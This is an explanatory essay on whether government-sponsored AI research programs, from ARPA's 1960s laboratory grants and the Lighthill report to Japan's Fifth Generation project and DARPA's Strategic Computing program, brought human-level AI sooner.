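# Do government-sponsored AI research programs speed progress toward human-level AI?

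## The question and the ways public money could speed AI up

Governments have paid for research on artificial intelligence since the 1950s, mostly through defense agencies, science foundations and industry ministries. Some laboratories received money with almost no conditions, while other teams had to deliver a particular machine by a particular date. More than one program began with a public promise of machines that think. It is hard to settle whether this spending brought such machines closer, because people mean several different things by the question and we can't observe what would have happened without the grants.

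### What the terms mean

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. For example, a single system could keep a firm's accounts, then run its complaints desk, then learn a new stock system when the firm changes suppliers, without engineers rebuilding it for each task.

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many definitions, including an older one under which human-level AI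 could do most of the tasks people do for pay.

The dispute over what "AGI" means is now public. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, a research society for the field, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition or a test. Musser wrote that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines met some older definitions years ago but by others still lack essential faculties. We can assess the history of public funding without settling the definition, by asking whether a program made any stated level of ability arrive sooner.

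General capability is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not built or trained for. A chatbot shows some of it when it drafts a letter to a landlord, finds the error in a spreadsheet and explains a knitting pattern. General capability is separate from skill at any one task. Musser's example of a superhuman but narrow system is a pocket calculator, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describes a scheme that labels AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Ben Goertzel, whose book helped popularize the term AGI early on, suggests in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that a rough practical sign of a narrow system is that a person has to reprogram or reconfigure it when the context changes a little.

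Narrow perception is skill at a fixed recognition task that does not carry over to other tasks. For example, a parking garage camera can read license plates in rain and at night but can't tell whether a car is blocking the fire exit. Perception is still part of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues count it as one of ten faculties. So progress in perception may or may not be progress in general capability, and telling which requires tests designed for the purpose.

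Acceleration is how much earlier a level of AI capability arrives than it would have without the program. Suppose a county grant opens a bridge in 2010, and a toll company would otherwise have opened one in 2013. The grant gained the town three years. It did not gain the town "a bridge", although the plaque will probably imply that it did. In symbols, for a capability level *L*,

*A*(*L*) = *T*₀(*L*) − *T*₁(*L*),

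where *T*₁ is the date at which *L* arrives with the program and *T*₀ the date at which it would have arrived without it. Historians can look up *T*₁, provided they agree on what counts as *L*. They can only estimate *T*₀, the counterfactual. Nothing guarantees that *A* is positive, either. A program that draws a generation of researchers into a dead end could push the date back.

### Three questions that sound like one

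We can ask whether a government AI program met its own goals, whether it produced useful research, and whether it brought general AI closer than it would otherwise have been. Debates about public funding often conflate these questions, though the answers can differ.

A government research program can miss its goal and still produce useful research. Suppose a ministry pays for a telephone that translates speech as people talk. The telephone never works, but the students who built it go on to found the country's speech industry. Whether the program brought human-level AI any sooner still depends on whether the students' methods worked for anything besides speech, and whether a company was about to find the same methods anyway. A program could also pass every milestone and produce nothing that anyone outside it wants.

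Useful by-products need particular care because supporters of public research like to cite them. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of American government support for computing, lists airline reservation systems, packet switching and the Global Positioning System as examples. It also cautions that such by-products can be called free only if the program was worth doing for its own sake, and that a direct search for the same inventions might have been cheaper and quicker. For AI, a by-product may also be worth billions without having any bearing on general capability.

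Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, asks whether a military should be pursuing machine intelligence in the first place. That is another separate question, because a program can be unwise and still change when human-level AI arrives.

### The argument for acceleration

The case that public programs speed up general AI runs roughly as follows.

1. Progress depends on people, ideas, data and computing, and more of these brings it sooner.
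2. Private investors underfund research whose benefits they cannot capture.
3. Public programs fill the gap, adding people, ideas, data or computing that would otherwise have been missing.
4. What they add is what general AI turns out to need.
5. So general AI arrives sooner.

Advocates seldom state premise 4, though the argument depends heavily on it. They also tend to have a slightly different conclusion in mind. For example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Accelerating AI Innovation* called for tens of billions of dollars and a national research infrastructure so that the United States would remain the world's leader in AI. But a program could change which country reaches human-level AI first without changing the date.

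Premise 2 has the best theory behind it. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed that theory around 1960, and the National Research Council explains it through two properties of knowledge. First, one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, so ten thousand laboratories can use a training method almost as cheaply as one. Second, keeping others from an idea while using it is costly, because showing that something can be done helps a rival work out how. Selling an idea is also difficult, because a buyer wants to know what it is before paying and by then already has part of it. A firm therefore weighs the whole cost of a project against only part of the benefit, and turns down projects that society would want.

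The theory says that firms pay for too little basic research, though they do pay for some. The National Research Council also describes conditions in which they pay for too much. One is a race, where a six-month lead over a competitor can be worth far more to a company than getting the product six months earlier is worth to its customers. That exception looks very large for AI in 2026. Musser writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment, so it is hard to describe the field as short of private money in general, though particular kinds of research within it may be. The premise that firms underinvest fits AI's early decades much better. The National Research Council writes that IBM, one of the field's first patrons, produced an internal report around 1960 that argued strongly against broad support for AI.

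As for premise 3, the most important thing public money adds may be trained researchers. University grants pay for both research and training, and much of what young researchers learn is know-how about making experiments work. This know-how never appears in papers, but researchers take it with them when they move to jobs in industry. Public research also shows firms where to look for advances and where looking is pointless. The National Research Council rates these indirect effects as more important than the well-known by-products. Economists call benefits that reach people outside the program "spillovers".

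### Where the objections land

The crowding-out objection to premise 3 is that public money replaces private money, or raises researchers' pay, without adding research. If only a hundred people can do a certain kind of work and all have jobs, a new grant mostly moves them between jobs and raises their pay, at least until universities train more. Terence Kealey, the subject of Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, goes further, arguing that public spending on civilian research lowers the total. By contrast, ITIF, a Washington think tank that advocates more research spending, argued in *five free market myths about increasing federal research funding* (2021) that federal research "crowds in" industry money by giving firms discoveries to build on. Both views could be right in different decades. Kealey's claim covers only civilian research, and most American federal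 money for AI in the twentieth century came from the Defense Department.

A skeptic may say instead that the work would have happened without public money. This denies premise 2, at least for the research in question, because it means there was no gap to fill. The standard example from biology is the Human Genome Project. When the company Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome, observers called for an end to the project's public funding because they considered it redundant. The economists Gans and Murray describe how the project's funders replied by stressing openness: they would release the data quickly and in full, while Celera kept tight control of its own. Openness affects how soon further progress comes, as well as fairness, because if two groups make the same discovery in the same year and only one publishes it, everyone else's next step depends on that group.

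Two further objections concern premise 4. The first is that an agency may back the wrong approach, and so pay for expertise and computers that general AI does not need. Defenders can rightly answer that a failed approach shows others where not to look, but this helps only if the failure is clear enough to learn from and the field has not meanwhile trained all its students in the failed method. The second is that rewarding narrow targets can steer work away from generality, even if the approach is sound. If next year's money depends on a score for recognizing words or objects, a sensible team will work on raising that score, which may improve for years without the system getting better at anything else.

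Some critics of premise 1 think money cannot force a technology before its time. Gwern Branwen's essay *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of an American program of the 1980s, presents this idea as a weak technological determinism. On this view, some bottlenecks are too big for one agency, whose budget is small next to the world economy, and the best it can do is "surf", putting limited funds into technologies as they mature. The four inputs in premise 1 are needed together. If computing is the scarce one, and its price falls at a pace set by the whole electronics industry, then more people and more ideas may do little until the computers arrive. This objection seems serious for both me-too programs and bold ones, though an agency could still gain some time by having trained people ready when the bottleneck clears.

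### Kinds of public money

"Government funding" covers arrangements with little in common, and the objections do not bear equally on all of them.

An open-ended grant pays a researcher or laboratory to explore a broad subject, with few stated objectives. The purest example may be the verbal agreement that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky made at MIT in 1957 with the head of a military-funded laboratory. According to the National Research Council, they received "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" and agreed in return to help supervise some graduate students. Such grants support people and ideas without setting a target, which makes it hard to tell whether they worked.

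Targeted programs set a goal in advance, with milestones and usually an end date. For example, an agency might ask for a machine that understands 1,000 spoken words within five years. Success is easier to judge, so the agency can stop funding work that fails. But someone has to choose the goal, and often the approach, before anyone knows what will work.

In a shared-task evaluation, all teams work on the same data and an outside body scores them on a hidden test set. The main product is a common measure of performance, along with the dataset. Markets tend to undersupply both. The National Research Council makes this point about technical standards like screw threads, which gain value as more people use them but which no single firm has much reason to develop for everyone else. The danger is that a contest, by design, directs research at a narrow target.

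Infrastructure is equipment or data that many groups share. MOSIS, a chip-making service subsidized by the US government, let students and researchers send in a design and receive a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars; it ran 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year, according to *ARPA and SCI*. A more recent US law started plans for a national AI "research resource" of computing capacity and datasets, the physics institute AIP reported. Funders of infrastructure can let its users choose the research approach, which makes the funders somewhat less likely to back the wrong one, but they still have to guess which equipment will matter.

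The last kind, state purchasing, may involve no research grant. The government buys cameras, software or chips, and the supplier gains revenue, experience and sometimes data. A customer as large as a government can sustain an industry, but it can also keep that industry busy making products the government already wants.

### DARPA and the NSF

Two American agencies come up often in this history. The first is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. President Eisenhower created it as ARPA in February 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, dropped it in 1993 and restored it in 1996, so both names refer to the same body. It has about 1,100 employees, a small staff for its budget request, which DARPA puts at $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027. Universities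 and companies do the research itself.

The key people at DARPA are its roughly 100 program managers. According to DARPA's page about them, they come from universities, industry or the military, define the challenges and milestones, choose the teams, and typically leave in less than five years. Traditionally they could give out money largely on their own judgment. *ARPA and SCI* reports that managers liked to joke that the agency was "75 entrepreneurs held together by a common travel agent". A manager can back an unusual idea within weeks, whether it is good or mistaken.

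The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the civilian counterpart, but it works very differently. Congress founded it in 1950 to support basic science, mostly at universities. Researchers propose their own projects, and panels of other scientists review them. This makes the NSF less dependent on one official's taste and probably more cautious, since an unfashionable proposal has to persuade reviewers who helped make other approaches popular.

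### Eight cases for comparison

Studying a single program can't test the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that program. The next best method is to compare programs that differ in type of funding, period and outcome.

ARPA's laboratory grants of the 1960s and 1970s are the closest example of open-ended funding. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing program set large targets and openly aimed at machine intelligence. DARPA's speech and language contests are the classic shared-task evaluations. Its Mind's Eye program, on understanding video, directly raises the question of perception versus generality, and its later programs on common sense and lifelong learning aimed at general capability. Public grants also supported neural networks after much of the field had given up on them. China combines research money,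 infrastructure and purchasing on a larger scale than the other programs. The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in 2025, uses the resources of the national laboratories to support AI for science.

Some of these programs are remembered as triumphs and others as fiascos, and the newest is too recent to have a reputation. They are not a random sample, because people remember the programs that went very well or very badly. A modest grant that brought a useful method forward by a year could easily have been forgotten.

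## ARPA's laboratory grants and the cuts of the 1970s

Before 1962, American AI research received small sums from several sources. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and companies paid their own employees to attend. Two of the four organizers, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, worked in industry. The National Research Council concluded in 1999 that the idea of AI came from the private sector but that the field's growth depended largely on public money.

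The first half of that finding needs a qualification. Although the workshop was privately funded, the military funded much of the work on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in mathematical logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw had written it by the summer of the workshop. They did much of the programming at RAND, a think tank established by the Air Force, on a computer the Air Force had paid for. The second half of the finding is better supported, mostly because of what ARPA did next.

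### Licklider's grants

In 1962 ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office under J.C.R. Licklider, a former MIT professor. Licklider argued that AI was a key to better systems for commanding military forces, and then let researchers define AI more or less as they liked. His office relied on existing government procedures, which the National Research Council says included money that did not expire at the end of the budget year, unsolicited proposals, contracts without competing bids, and multiyear funding. The historians Roland and Shiman, whom the Good Science Project quotes, describe officials simply telephoning a researcher to ask if he or she would be interested in a project.

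ARPA required neither formal competition nor specific results, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a history column in Communications of the ACM. Licklider later returned to MIT to run an ARPA-funded project, then went back to ARPA for a second term, moves that an ethics office would probably question today. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT with military funding, wrote that AI in those decades had "a wildly indulgent master".

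Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, had $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it, about $770,000, on AI. That annual spending was about a hundred times the cost of the Dartmouth workshop. ARPA also supported Newell and Simon's group at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) and the laboratory that John McCarthy started after moving to Stanford in 1963. In 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organization, opened its AI center in 1966.

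ARPA's total spending on AI is hard to state because much of it was inside larger programs, but the agency clearly provided a large share of AI funding. The National Research Council credits it with most of the American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. According to Communications of the ACM, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than all the world's other funders combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford.

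It is hard to name a company that would have funded this work in ARPA's place. IBM had already become less interested in AI by about 1960, and the NSF made few grants for computing research in that decade. The argument that private investors underfund basic research therefore fits this case very well. However, the Air Force and the Navy had funded AI before ARPA did, and they would probably have continued. Without Licklider's office, the field would likely have been much smaller and still dependent on military money.

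### What the money bought

Some of the money paid for time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. This let researchers test and fix a program in one sitting. McCarthy wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the first proposals for time-sharing had AI motivations.

The grants also sustained a community of programmers who used Lisp, a language that McCarthy began at MIT in 1958 with help from IBM's Rochester. ARPA can take some credit for the community but not for inventing the language, which McCarthy began four years before Licklider's office opened. Lisp stores everything as lists, which can contain other lists. The formula *x* × (*x* + 1) becomes a list of three items: "times", "*x*", and a second list containing "plus", "*x*" and "1". A program can take such a list apart and build a new one, which is most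 of what algebra and logical proof require. Lisp programs are lists too, so one program can write another and run it. Because lists grow and shrink unpredictably, Lisp tracks which memory is still in use and recycles the rest.

Automatic memory management spread far beyond AI. The National Research Council traces Lisp's influence through to Java, one of the main commercial languages of the 1990s. But McCarthy himself conceded that ideas of this kind "might have been but weren't developed without AI in mind", which suggests that someone else would have found them before long.

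SRI's main project was Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. Its planning program, STRIPS, described each action by what had to be true beforehand and what the action would change. To push a box through a doorway, for example, the robot had to be next to the box, and afterward the box would be in the other room. The program looked for a chain of actions leading from the current situation to the desired one.

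For finding routes, Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael at SRI devised a search method called A*. For each place *n* that the robot could go next, the program adds the distance traveled to get there, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the distance left, *h*(*n*):

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

The program always explores the place with the lowest total. Suppose one doorway is 4 meters away and 9 meters from the goal in a straight line, and another is 3 meters away but 12 meters from the goal. The totals are 13 and 15, so the program starts with the doorway 4 meters away. A real route is never shorter than a straight line, so no route through a place can be shorter than that place's total. Once the program has a complete route that is no longer than any other total on its list, no untried route can be shorter.

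Route planners and video games still use A* and its descendants. The wider idea of search guided by an estimate also survived. In Shakey's day people supplied the estimates, but programs can now learn them. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes game-playing programs that learn from experience how to score a position, and then search for moves that lead to good scores.

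ARPA's grants also trained many researchers. Enrollment at the AI centers grew rapidly in the first decade of funding, and their graduates went on to other universities and to companies. But a handful of laboratories still set the field's direction in 1977. At its main international conference that year, which drew nearly 1,000 people, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Marvin Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of them.

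### Forecasts and results

In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organizations. He expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. Similar forecasts continued after ten years of ARPA funding. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, reported letters in which respected scientists wrote of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000.

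By 1972 the field had produced some impressive programs. Everett's *A Protean Technology*, DARPA's own retrospective, mentions Mac Hack VI, an MIT chess program that beat a ranked player in a tournament in the 1960s. DENDRAL, a Stanford program first funded by NASA and later by ARPA, worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements about as well as expert chemists for certain classes of compound. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could hold a slow conversation about colored blocks on a simulated table. But none of these programs could do another's task, and the best chess programs still played only at the level of a good English club player.

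Simon's deadline passed in 1985 without anything close to what he had described. Hype alone doesn't explain this, because, as Communications of the ACM points out, people made similarly rash promises in those years about computer graphics and databases, and those fields eventually delivered more than was promised.

### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, had no background in AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Communications of the ACM states that the Council commissioned him to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's main center for AI. His argument is still worth considering.

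Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. The bridge included work on chess and common-sense problem solving. He thought automation and brain modeling had clear aims and respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. The bridge was supposed to supply general methods that made AI a single subject, and he thought it was failing.

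Lighthill's main reason was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. Everett gives about 35 possible moves in a typical chess position, so looking seven moves ahead means considering 35⁷ possibilities, or about 64 billion. Programs can use rules of thumb to rule out most moves, but Lighthill objected that people had to supply those rules separately for each subject. He concluded that the intelligence in a chess program belonged to its programmers. He thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever" and that it was unrealistic to expect one in the twentieth century that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

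The Council published the survey with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that the so-called bridge was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behavior. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that learning to represent human knowledge in a program was part of the science, whoever supplied the knowledge. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which aeronautical engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's.

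The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him and pointed out that several techniques credited to AI had earlier origins elsewhere. He conceded that the theorem behind A* was a general principle of the kind AI researchers were looking for. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, accepted the criticism of AI as technology but valued AI as a way to build precise theories of the mind.

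McCarthy's review argued, much as Sutherland's had, that Lighthill had left out the study of problem solving itself. But McCarthy admitted that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that some inventors of supposedly universal methods had published predictions that failed.

Lighthill was much more accurate about timing than his correspondents, since no such general system appeared before 2000. He was less reliable on particular tasks. He judged handwriting recognition completely out of reach, yet in the 1990s a group at AT&T trained a neural network to read handwritten characters. He was largely right about programs that depended on people to write their knowledge down, but programs could also extract knowledge from data, as this network did, and he had dismissed learning as feasible only for tiny vocabularies. Sutherland and McCarthy did not press the case for learning either, and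 McCarthy thought it would have to wait for better ways to represent knowledge.

### What happened after the cuts

American funding had started to change before Lighthill wrote his report. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI a formal budget line, which brought more scrutiny and demands for interim reports. In November of that year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use to the military. (Communications of the ACM dates a law restricting ARPA in this way to 1973, but the National Research Council gives the 1969 statute's number and date.) The Defense Department moved several of its basic computing programs to the NSF.

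After Lighthill's report, a new Defense Department panel assessed ARPA's AI work and raised some of the same doubts. ARPA cut robotics funding, which hurt SRI, and moved the money toward research tied to military missions. Accounts differ on Lighthill's role in this shift. The sociologist James Fleck thought the report considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, whereas the AI researcher Saul Amarel said it "didn't affect this country".

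In Britain, the report led to what the introduction to the *Lighthill Report* volume calls a massive loss of confidence in AI among academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Some research continued, but there was no new attempt at a major program until a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings contributed to the government's Alvey Programme for computing.

This looks like a natural experiment, with funding falling much further in one country than in the other. But it is a rough one, for several reasons:

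- The two countries were far apart to begin with. Sutherland wrote in 1972 that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, so Britain's later weakness can't all be due to the cuts.
- The American "cut" was mostly a change of terms. By the National Research Council's account, ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much.
- Britain was too small a part of the field for its losses to move the world's date by much. Sutherland credited almost all recent progress to the United States, and most of that to Project MAC, Stanford and SRI.

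An experiment that suddenly cut off ARPA's money to its three favored universities in, say, 1970 would have settled the question, but nobody ran it.

The American field as a whole kept growing. Membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM, while the parent association grew by less than 50% over the nine years to 1978. So AI no longer needed open-ended grants to attract people. The earlier grants may still have been necessary, since the people ARPA had trained were by then teaching at other universities. Membership also measures interest in the field rather than its progress.

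### Does building a field count as acceleration?

The National Research Council has strong evidence that public money built the field, although it relied mostly on published accounts, laboratories' own reports and interviews with leaders of AI centers, who had reason to think well of the grants. Building the field sped up progress only if researchers achieved some ability sooner as a result, and whether they did depends on the ability. ARPA probably brought forward a robot that plans its own route and a program that converses about blocks by several years, because few others would have bought the computers.

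The gain for human-level AI is much less certain, because today's leading systems descend from neural networks, which ARPA's favored laboratories mostly did not pursue. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that cast doubt on the perceptron, an early neural network. Alspector and Dietterich write that traditional AI then dominated research and funding for about fifteen years. A critic could reasonably argue that ARPA trained a generation of researchers in the wrong methods and made neural networks unfashionable.

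Whether ARPA's critics or its defenders are right, its grants could have changed the pace of AI progress only so much. Alspector and Dietterich explain that earlier researchers could not train networks with many layers largely because they lacked the computing power. If so, even the best choice of grants in 1965 could not have produced modern AI by 1985, and poor choices could not have delayed it by close to twenty years. My best guess is that the AI grants brought human-level AI slightly closer, mainly by ensuring that trained people and computer science departments were in place when the hardware improved.

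Licklider's office may have done more for modern AI by funding computer networking than by funding AI research. The networking work led to the internet, which Communications of the ACM traces to one of Licklider's ideas. Modern neural networks learn from enormous datasets, many of which researchers assembled from the internet.

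## Japan's Fifth Generation and America's Strategic Computing program

In 1982, while British AI was still short of money after the Lighthill report, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The ministry called them the Fifth Generation because engineers had defined earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. A year later, DARPA proposed Strategic Computing, a program with much the same aim.

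The Japanese project made it easier to win support for the American one. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that many members of Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union, and that computer scientists saw it as both a threat and a way to get more money. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they had finished. One official had worried that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. Roland and Shiman completed the book anyway, without getting full access to DARPA's files.

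### Japan's bet on logic

The ministry spent a little over 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, mostly through a new Tokyo institute called ICOT, whose researchers came on loan from Japanese computer companies. The project combined logic programming with parallel machines.

In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, and the computer works out which of them to use and in what order. Suppose a program has two rules and a list of direct ferries between islands. The first rule is that you can get from *A* to *C* if a ferry runs there directly. The second is that you can get from *A* to *C* if a ferry runs from *A* to some island *B* and you can get from *B* to *C*. Asked for a way from Crete to Corsica, the computer picks a ferry leaving Crete and applies the same rules to the island where that ferry lands. If it runs out of ferries, it returns to its last choice and tries another,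 without the programmer having to spell out the search.

Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. Computers of the time performed perhaps tens of thousands of inferences per second, and the Japanese planners wanted between 100 million and a billion. They hoped to reach that speed by running many processors in parallel, for example by using a separate processor to check each ferry out of Crete.

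This is hard because processors that follow different ferries make different guesses about *B*, so the machine has to keep separate copies of many half-finished answers. ICOT's researchers avoided the problem with a new language, KL1. A KL1 processor tests a short condition attached to each rule, commits to one rule whose condition holds, and never goes back to try the others. This made parallel programs practical, but programmers had to write any search themselves, and automatic search had been a large part of the appeal.

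By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and an operating system written in KL1. The fastest machine ran at around 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range. Researchers used the machines for experiments in legal reasoning, chip design and genetics. One of their theorem provers settled some open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. But the project had not delivered practical machine translation, which Roland and Shiman call a large part of its motivation. It was also nowhere near building a machine that could reason about any subject it was given.

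Few people outside the project wanted an inference machine, because ordinary computers had become so fast. The planners had not expected this, and neither had DARPA, which predicted that better circuits would speed up single-processor machines by at most 20 to 30 percent a year, or 6 to 14 times over a decade. From the mid-1980s, microprocessors improved by about 50 percent a year, or nearly 60 times over a decade. At that rate, a special machine designed to be ten times as fast as today's ordinary computers, but which took five years to build, would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the ordinary computers available when it was finished. American makers of computers specialized for Lisp lost their market to ordinary workstations in the same way.

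Roland and Shiman credit the Fifth Generation with strengthening Japan's computing industry, but find that America's lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Even some supporters of Strategic Computing thought Japan had been pursuing the wrong approach before the United States responded, which would mean Congress overestimated the threat.

### DARPA's plan of October 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan behind the American program, promised computers with human-like abilities to plan and reason. It illustrated the need for machines that could adapt on the spot with an example from a then-recent conflict. A computer-controlled radar worked well until enemy aircraft began approaching in groups of four and then suddenly splitting up in four directions. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them and lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but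 programmers had to write the fix back home and fly it to the radar sites, which took several days.

The plan arranged the work in layers, which officials drew as a pyramid. At the bottom were networks, design tools and research computers. Above them came chips, and then computer architectures, especially parallel ones. The next layer held four kinds of AI software: vision, speech recognition, understanding of written language, and expert systems. At the top were three military applications:

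- The Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself on reconnaissance missions.
- The Pilot's Associate would advise a fighter pilot in the cockpit.
- A battle management system would help naval commanders judge threats and plan operations.

Each layer set requirements for the one below it and used what that layer produced. For example, the vehicle needed to recognize roads and obstacles while moving. That required vision software, which needed computers hundreds or thousands of times faster than those of 1983 and small enough to fit on board.

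DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had insisted on the applications. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, preferred to develop the technology and see what it made possible. Cooper thought that Congress would not pay for a "technology base" unless someone explained what it was for. The plan kept both Kahn's pyramid, which implied building the technology base first, and Cooper's timeline, which required work on the applications to start at once.

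Much depended on expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One rule might be: if fuel pressure is falling and the tank is not empty, suspect a stuck valve. The program compares its rules with the known facts, "fires" a rule that applies, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats. The plan asked for much bigger and faster systems than anyone had built:

| System | Rules | Speed |
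|---|---|---|
| Typical expert system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 rules per second |
| Land vehicle (navigation) | 6,500 | 7,000 rules per second |
| Pilot's Associate | Several thousand just to monitor basic flight systems | Perhaps 100 times the 1983 rate |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion computer instructions per second |
| General goal for expert systems | 30,000 | 12,000 rules per second, at up to five times real time |

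Faster computers could help with the last column but not with the middle one, because people had to write the rules. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA knew about this bottleneck and heavily emphasized tools for acquiring knowledge, including some that would extract it directly from experts, text and data.

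Strategic Computing also aimed to build what Roland and Shiman call a generic expert system, a program with the reasoning machinery already built in. A user would load knowledge about flying, logistics or medicine and start work. Of the initiative's goals, this was the closest to general capability.

The plan's summary put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. By the time the program ended in 1993, DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68, according to account records that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

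### The vehicle

The plan called for a vehicle that could drive up to 50 kilometers cross-country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Vision was the main obstacle. DARPA described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. It estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the time could execute 30 to 40 million.

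Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, and a colleague asked vision researchers for reasonable milestones. Kelly later recalled that he then "sort of added twenty percent to them". After the researchers objected, he settled on a schedule that they still considered too hard, though he thought it was too easy.

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984 and built a boxy eight-wheeled vehicle about ten feet high. Its software looked for the edges of the road in the camera's picture, calculated a line of points down the middle, checked these against earlier pictures, and steered along them. In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 meters of road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. In November 1987 it reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h. It had passed its tests, but its top speed was a third of the plan's target.

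That summer the vehicle had also crossed open country, avoiding gullies and bushes, on a route its software had planned from a digital map. Roland and Shiman describe this as a first for an autonomous vehicle.

The vehicle's vision system remained unreliable. Shadows, road repairs, dirt tracked onto the pavement by other vehicles, and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the asphalt all caused errors. The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following methods. The first sometimes modeled the road as folding back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, so it failed on hills. The third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

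The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robot vehicle and had put little into the project. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

### The cockpit and the fleet

The Pilot's Associate needed several expert systems to work together, covering mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulator. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised on evasive action and released flares. But according to the Good Science Project, it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight.

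Ordinary chips were improving fast enough to close that gap in four or five years, but the software had more serious problems. The expert systems gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced these conflicts by adding a model of what the pilot was trying to do, but they could not get the system to recognize certain maneuvers reliably and predict where the aircraft would end up. The project was nearing its end by around 1991, and the system never went into service.

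Battle management was the success of the three. Developers tested its main version at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, in a room next to the operations center that received the same incoming data. Naval officers used each prototype and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours. A related system for aircraft carriers was useful enough to go to sea in 1986, though it did not yet run in real time.

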